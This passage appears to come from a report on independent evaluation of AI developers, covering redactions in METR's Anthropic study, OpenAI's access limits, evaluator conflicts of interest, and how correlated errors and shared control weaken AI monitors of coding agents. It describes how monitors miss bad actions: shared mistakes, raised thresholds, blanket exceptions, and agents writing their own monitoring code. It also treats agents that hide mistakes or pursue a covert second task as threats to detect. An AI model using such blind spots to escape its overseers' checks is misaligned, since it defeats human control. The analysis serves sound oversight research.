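| Redaction right | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information |
| Right to disclose redactions | None | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | Yes, and METR may dispute them publicly | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

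OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public got a broad summary. Because METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had removed, a reader of the summary can't tell whether a missing topic was unimportant, unexamined or embarrassing. In METR's later work at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, the evaluators have the right to disclose redactions, so they can at least show readers where there is a gap.

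The evaluators also gained more time. The pilot took about six person-weeks and the Anthropic study about 28. Apollo's team of six would put in roughly 100 person-weeks over four months if everyone worked full time.

Even that is small next to the work of a large AI company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and notes that large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell would still rather have the six than no one. His objection rules out treating their work as an audit of the whole company, but six people could still investigate a few well-chosen questions properly.

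### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

METR published the results of its Anthropic study on 5 November. METR investigated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models compared with its earlier pace, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Both affect how long people have to prepare for more dangerous systems. Outsiders can't work them out from product launches, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

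According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

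The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. These scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR describes this in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* as roughly two years of historical progress in one year.

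According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher than the figure of 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included test scores for newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still attribute the recent gains to a single jump. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

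Even with these scores, METR's estimate depends heavily on judgment. The confidence interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the choice of models. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to these tests than its rivals'. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the METR team was not unanimous.

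METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's progress has gone from 1 to 2 units a year, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 units a year. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause.

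The interviews and internal messages also gave METR material that would have misled a careless evaluator. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Someone who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for the computers to run them.

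### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by summarizing the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

METR used its right to disclose this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how well a company uses its computing power), and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed.

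METR saw no evidence of a significant obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the study. Because the evidence on obstacles is missing, readers can't see what changed METR's mind or judge whether its conclusion is right.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

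His argument is strongest for methods, because a description of a better way to train models would help every rival. It is weaker for totals, such as how much more Anthropic gets from the same computing power than it did a year earlier, although a rival might learn even from a total how much there is to gain. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had financial reasons to care what investors read. Readers can't tell which consideration led to which redaction. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

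Anthropic also affected what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The check would have helped show whether Anthropic, which calls for a slower pace of AI development, was using its own resources accordingly. The withdrawal is public only because METR disclosed it.

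METR's embedded role may produce a more open report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories Anthropic can redact. Reuters describes the same three categories as off limits to METR. Both accounts could be right, since an employee might accidentally mention such a detail to METR. Forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress don't obviously belong in any of these categories, so if the full list is about this narrow, Anthropic would have to leave much more of that evidence in the report.

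### The public and private risk reports

METR published a second document the same day. In August, Anthropic had released a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would greatly speed up AI research. METR had also read a private version, so it could check whether the public one gave a fair impression.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

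METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. "Less than two" was therefore literally correct for that indicator, but the 0.03 gap was far smaller than the uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

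In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This is the clearest case so far of an outside evaluator using private access to correct a company's public account. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting readers learn about the private wording, since it had the right to remove any non-public information from the review. But the correction came almost three months after the report.

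A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, reads the public version as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

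METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times fits either view. The two sides also have to compare the same things. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks against one earlier period, while the policy compares overall progress with the fastest earlier rate. Some of the evidence that would help settle the matter is in the part that Anthropic removed.

### OpenAI's limits on access

Several safety researchers thought OpenAI's November agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. In its announcement, OpenAI lists discussions with staff among the resources it provides "based on what each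 evaluation needs", which is consistent with her account.

Apollo has published its rules for such conversations. Suppose an evaluator of the coding agent worked under the same rules, and an engineer wanted to tell them that the night shift ignores one type of alarm. If the company hasn't approved this engineer in advance, the evaluator must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with them. The evaluator also can't publish what the engineer said unless the company formally confirms it or the evaluator establishes it independently, perhaps from the alarm records. If the company refuses to confirm it, the evaluator may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

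The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, because one engineer can be wrong about what colleagues do. The approval rule is harder to defend, because the company learns which employee wants to talk before the evaluator knows what the employee has to say. Many employees may prefer to say nothing so soon after OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in a dispute about sharing information. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

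None of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack either, according to Von Arx. Old messages would show them what employees told each other when a problem came up, rather than what employees say to an evaluator in an interview. The Slack polls in METR's study at Anthropic were weak evidence, but an evaluator investigating ignored alarms could learn a lot from the messages between the people on duty.

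OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

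Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions when nobody was forcing it to, but that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, went further and called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in open conflict with OpenAI, but the published terms support his complaint that the assessors don't have the same access as employees.

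Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can list the questions it was unable to assess. On paper, these terms protect unwelcome findings better than those of METR's study at Anthropic did. But The Geek reports that OpenAI may restrict what Apollo sees for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property. These limits could stop Apollo from reaching an unwelcome finding.

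### Ties between the evaluators and the companies

METR takes no fees and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money. It still can't see anything without their permission, and it acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

METR's record with Anthropic is mildly reassuring on this point. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and framing, and to an argument that did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access that exceeded METR's expectations. So METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning without losing access, though a company may tolerate criticism of a survey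 more easily than a finding that it should stop training a model.

METR also gained more freedom to comment on redactions. In an updated version of the May review, it noted that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. By October, its embedded role allowed it to say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

Personal ties are another reason for doubt. The field is small, and many people in it have worked together, funded one another or married. In 2022, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and the sister of its chief executive. These facts don't show that METR has softened its findings. They mainly affect its independence in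 appearance, because an informed outsider deciding how far to trust METR's account of secret evidence would want to know about them.

Moving between jobs can create a more immediate conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team that studied Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work. The review was a sensible safeguard, but it was less likely to catch what the person chose not to pursue, such as an awkward set of figures they never asked for, than problems in what they wrote.

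Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent of it, which rules out owning its shares or receiving funding from it. This excludes the most obvious financial ties but can miss a shared business interest. For example, Faculty, which Anthropic is also considering as an evaluator, belongs to Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools and would gain if customers trusted them.

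Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar problem. It will use its own software platform to help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs, and will publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire's tools help fix a model, a later Goodfire report on that model's behavior would partly review Goodfire's own work. A success would also advertise the platform. Goodfire's help is still just as useful to OpenAI's engineers, its main audience, but the published findings are weaker evidence for everyone else.

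Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but a small company that has received an offer from a large client may also hope for a better one later.

METR took part in the pilot, the study of research speed, the top tier at Anthropic and the November agreements at OpenAI. This gives it some bargaining power, because a company that excluded the best-known evaluator would have to explain why. But it also means that problems METR tends to overlook may go undetected at both companies. OpenAI also chose three other organisations with different methods, which reduces that danger a little.

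### Evidence or a trusted verdict

Six weeks before the November report, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that people were too eager for outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. She thinks those claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator who pronounced a company safe would therefore be giving an opinion on an open scientific question. She thinks evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

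Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves, as scientists do when they read one another's work. Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which competitors find hard to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. And everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly, so a company would gain less by inviting a lenient one.

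That last benefit is relevant to METR's ties to Anthropic. If METR published its evidence, outsiders could look for signs of leniency in the analysis instead of speculating about who knows whom. Readers of the November report can do this only in part, because they can examine the test scores and the different ways of fitting a trend to them, but not most of the evidence that METR found more informative. METR acknowledges that the report does not achieve transparency about its evidence.

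Cotra accepts that evaluators will never publish everything. She worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which described METR's methods but not the instructions it gave to the AI agents that helped with the analysis. She still believed that a careful reader could interpret the results about as well as she could.

McCandlish's defence of the redactions raises the harder objection to Cotra's argument. Cotra wants rivals to learn the details of one another's safety work from public reports, but if those reports included evidence about research speed, rivals would also learn how to make models more capable. Her argument therefore applies best to evidence about how companies test, train and monitor models for safety. A company can plausibly claim that some evidence about research speed is dangerous to publish, and an evaluator may be able to offer little more than a verdict and a description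 of what is missing.

Evidence of weaknesses in monitoring could help an attacker, but most of that danger passes once the company fixes them. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses from the summer pilot that affected its working safeguards, so it now has less reason to keep so much of the 61-page report private. METR and Redwood expect future such evaluations to be more transparent.

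## When can one AI system check another independently?

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. A person who judged one decision every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would get through about 60,000 in a month. Anthropic would need more than 16,000 such people to judge every decision, and the agents would spend most of their time waiting for those judgments.

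Anthropic uses automated monitors. One checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another examines the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

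A fixed rule can block a command that someone has already listed as dangerous. A monitor has to interpret an unfamiliar series of commands to judge whether it is harmless, so developers often use another language model as the monitor. That model may be closely related to the agent it monitors, or even be a copy of it.

A monitor that uses the same model as a coding agent may share the agent's mistakes. For example, both might mistake an outsider's server for one of the company's, and the monitor would then let the agent upload code to it. A different model might recognise that the server is an outsider's, but that wouldn't help if the manager of the coding-agent team had told the monitor to ignore uploads until after the launch. Whether a monitor's errors are independent of the agent's is therefore a separate question from whether the people who run the monitor are independent.

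### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If they tend to miss the same actions, the figure is higher. The correlation φ (phi) measures this tendency, and is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the monitors always miss the same actions. If each monitor misses a bad action with probability p, then:

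chance that both miss = p² + φp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss a fraction p of bad actions, chance alone would make them both miss p² of those actions. The share they both miss can't be larger than p, so it can exceed chance by at most p − p², which is p(1 − p). φ is the fraction of that maximum excess that actually occurs. If each monitor misses 10% and φ = 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of bad actions, so 55 out of 1,000 get past both monitors instead of the 10 expected by chance.

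| Correlation φ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between monitors' misses increases their joint failure rate by a larger factor when each monitor misses less. At φ = 0.5, two monitors that each miss 10% fail together about five times as often as independent ones would, while two that each miss 1% fail together about 50 times as often.

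Adding more monitors may not help much. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad actions, including the same 5% that no available model can detect, and their other misses are independent. Two monitors together then miss about 5.3%, and three miss about 5.0%. Adding more can't bring the rate below 5%.

The same formula applies to an agent and its monitor when the harm comes from a mistake, such as misidentifying a server. Deliberate misbehaviour is a different problem, but a monitor can also fail to report it in a model it resembles.

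### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote on the results. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, in which a system controlling parts of the wings disconnected if its two programs disagreed. Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

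Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had passed several million tests.

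Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with these failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when chance would have produced about two, though the correlation between their failures was only 0.22. When failures are this rare, even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of independence.

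Knight and Leveson traced the common faults they described to gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not to the specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Recruiting at two universities didn't prevent this, since the common faults involved programs from both. Even the student with the most professional experience of such systems shared several faults with others.

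Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Or testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the same could happen with AI models, because developers fix the errors their tests reveal and may all fail to test for the same things.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

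Butler and Finelli went further in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and argued that testing cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 runs and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million runs. A team would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher.

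Monitors that miss one bad action in ten are much easier to test. A developer can stage 1,000 bad actions and count how many get past both monitors. If each monitor misses 100, and 55 of those get past both, φ is 0.5. This result holds only for the kinds of misbehaviour the developer knows how to stage, but it is better than assuming independence.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with multiple versions of a program because language models have made them so cheap to write. If the same model writes every version, there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was with the students' programs.

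### Do language models fail together?

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 from another leaderboard, Helm. Each Helm question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match on a third of the questions that both got wrong. The pairs in the study matched on 60%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched on 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

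When two models both got a question wrong, having the same developer raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, after controlling for other features of the models. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, even if different companies had built them.

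Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer that used one of these models to check the other would have had almost no protection against shared mistakes, even though the models came from different companies.

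These percentages are not values of φ, because Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two models' wrong answers match on questions both got wrong. A monitor that can only pass or flag an action has only one way to miss a bad one, so two monitors that both miss it always make the same error. For such monitors, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to φ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they coincide on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. In this simple form, the measure equals φ for two equally accurate monitors tested on bad actions. The full version also counts different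 wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The 39 models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which showed their actual accuracy. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity.

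Much of that correlation could arise because good models resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had already shown in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models used as judges can recognise and favour their own text. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that excluding a model from judging its own work isn't enough to prevent this bias, because judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

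The bias can arise without anything like loyalty. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. They found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. A monitor weaker than the coding agent might therefore also flag good work that it can't follow.

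Both studies found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. If this trend continues, developers will find it harder to get an independent monitor just as people become less able to spot the mistakes themselves.

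These results may not apply to monitors. The studies used models far weaker than those developers ran internally in 2026, and their main tests were exam-style questions, whereas a monitor has to notice suspicious actions in a long log. Goel and colleagues also couldn't show that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knew how to make a model less similar without also making it worse.

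Kim and colleagues' other experiment complicates the case for using diverse models. They simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But when the firms had jobs to fill, they hired the best applicants most reliably by using each AI company's latest model. Those models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed this in this setting.

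### A different developer, training set or size

A monitor from another developer probably makes somewhat different mistakes from the agent, but the leaderboard results suggest that the gain may be small. The stronger reason to use one is that the agent's developer can't retrain the monitor's model. If the agent's training taught it to hide its mistakes, another company's model is also less likely to have been trained the same way. However, the developer has to show its internal logs to a competitor's model, and the competitor may change or withdraw that model.

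The effect of different training data is harder to estimate, because neither study isolated it. Different companies already train on different collections of text, and their models still make many of the same mistakes. Those collections probably overlap a great deal, and some may include text written by other companies' models. In a related setting, Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker model's answers and found that the stronger model improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes.

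A smaller monitor is cheaper and faster to run, which matters if it has to approve every action within seconds. Kim and colleagues found that models of similar size made more similar mistakes, so a smaller monitor may also have slightly less correlated errors. But it will usually miss more bad actions. If two monitors miss bad actions with probabilities p and q, the chance that both miss is pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where φ is the correlation between their misses.

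Suppose a developer wants to add a second monitor to one that misses 10% of what it should catch. Adding an equally good monitor whose correlation with the first is 0.5 would reduce the share missed by both to 5.5%. A smaller monitor that misses 25% would reduce it to 3.8% if its correlation with the first were 0.1, but only to 6.4% if the correlation were 0.3. The smaller monitor is the better choice only if its correlation is below about 0.23, so the developer has to measure the correlation before choosing.

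A monitor can also be too weak for the agent it watches. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed an agent's actions to detect whether the agent was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A small monitor that works well today may therefore fail after the developer upgrades the agent.

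Checks that don't use a language model may offer more independence than a model from another company. A rule that blocks uploads to any address outside a fixed list doesn't rely on interpreting the agent's explanation for an upload, though someone may have put the wrong address on the list. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about hardware, whose designers looked for ways in which several parts could fail together and changed the designs to prevent them, rather than relying on luck to make separate designs differ.

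### Who controls the monitor?

Two monitors whose mistakes are unrelated can still fail together if the same manager controls both. Suppose each gives every action a suspicion score, raises an alarm above 50 and misses 10% of bad actions. Before a launch, the head of the coding-agent team raises both thresholds to 70 to reduce false alarms, and each monitor now misses 30%. Even if their misses are still independent, the share of bad actions that both miss rises from 1% to 9%.

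Exceptions can do more damage than thresholds. If the team tells both monitors to ignore uploads to a certain server, both will miss every bad upload to it, however different their models are. There may be a good reason for the exception, such as a backup that sets off hundreds of alarms a day. But it is risky to let the people who benefit most from fewer alarms decide which ones to turn off.

A monitor can also become lenient without anyone intending it. Someone has to decide which alarms were false so that the monitoring team can adjust the monitor. The engineers who run the agent know best what it was doing, but they also want fewer interruptions. If they mark some true alarms as false and the monitoring team retrains the monitor on their answers, it will learn to pass similar actions. A reviewer who looks only at the settings won't notice, because nobody will have lowered a threshold.

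Whoever decides what the monitor receives also has considerable power over it. A monitor that reads only the agent's commands may miss a plan that is obvious from the agent's written reasoning. One that reads only the agent's summary of its work depends on the agent for its evidence. Control over updates also gives power over the monitor. If the developer moves both agent and monitor to a new model on the same day, the monitor's last test result may be a poor guide to how well it works now.

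AI agents could easily end up writing some of the code that monitors them at a company like Anthropic, where more than 90% of AI research and development involved AI as a collaborator or leader by August 2026, according to Raj. A person who approves such code might catch an obvious weakness but miss a subtle one.

If a separate team controls the monitor, the coding agent's manager no longer has direct influence over it, though the manager and the team may still answer to the same executive. An outside firm could run the monitor instead, but if it used the developer's model, the developer would still decide when that model changed and what it cost to run.

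Outsiders have started to test these monitoring systems. METR lists among its work a March 2026 red-teaming exercise, in which testers attacked Anthropic's internal agent monitoring to look for weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Such tests can show how well a monitor worked at the time, but they provide less assurance about its later performance unless the evaluator can also see later changes to the monitor's thresholds, exceptions and instructions.

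### Anthropic's self-rated index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research was being done by its own model, Claude. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

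Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these measurements on internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings, which is a form of self-review. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

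A small error in the ratings could noticeably change the result. Suppose the rating model wrongly classified 10% of AL3 work as AL4 and made no other mistakes. With about 90% of the work at AL3 or above, a reported share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of about 19%. The error could also go the other way, for instance if records credited humans with work that Claude had mostly done. The studies of self-preference don't show which way the error would go, because they tested whether judges favoured certain answers, not how they divided credit for a project.

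The February figure is some evidence that the rating model doesn't often mistake AL3 for AL4. If AI was already collaborating on much of the work then, frequent mistakes of this kind should have pushed the figure above 1%. This evidence applies to August only if Anthropic used the same rating model and instructions for both months. If it used a newer model for August, some of the increase could come from the change in rating model.

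Anthropic's commercial interest could also affect the choice of method. A high figure advertises Claude's abilities and supports Anthropic's argument that the industry needs to slow down. It could equally alarm regulators or suggest that the company is close to the limits in its own safety policy. These incentives conflict, so it's hard to say whether a biased method would make the figure too high or too low.

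Surveying employees instead might not be more accurate. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research and thought the staff survey's questions weren't detailed enough. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A model that reads thousands of work records at least doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and someone else can repeat its ratings.

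METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't confirm the index, because the two measure different things. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding it up if people would have done that work just as fast. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even outsiders who had seen it could reasonably disagree about the company's pace.

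Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans for outside evaluators to monitor figures like these. A useful check would be for people to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's ratings. If the evaluators only ran Claude on the records again, they would probably get a similar answer whether or not the original was right.

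### Reading a developer's records with its own models

Outside evaluators often have more records than they can read. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, and they gave much of their analysis to AI agents. The developer's own model may be the easiest to use, especially when the developer provides it free. The developer may also forbid evaluators from sending confidential logs to a rival's model, so they can use only the developer's model or a less capable one that they run themselves.

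If the agent, the monitor and the evaluator's search tool all run on related models, the monitor and the search tool may both miss a harmful upload that the agent judged harmless. The evaluator may then report that it searched every log and found nothing the monitor had missed. The developer could also change the search tool's model during the investigation, or the model's safeguards could make it refuse to analyse some of the records.

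The developer's model may still be the best choice. It may be better at following long technical logs than anything else available, and Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment shows that a more accurate model can be worth using despite correlated errors. The evaluator needs to know how often the model misses things in these particular records. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and judged model against known correct answers, since a judge that works well on one model may score another too highly.

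Suppose the evaluator of the coding agent has 100,000 transcripts and the developer's model flags 500 of them. Reading those 500 will reveal false alarms but not misses, so the evaluator also has to read some of the transcripts that the model passed. If one in 200 of these contains misbehaviour, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such transcript. If only one in 2,000 does, the evaluator would need to read about 6,000 for the same chance, which is more than a small team can manage in a week.

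Running a second company's model over the same transcripts would cost less than having people read them all, and the transcripts on which the two models disagreed would be a good place for people to start. Comparing the models would not reveal misbehaviour that both missed. The evaluator would still need people to read randomly chosen transcripts, or an employee who knew which ones to open, to find it.

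## Which safeguards are proposed, and what does each one fix?

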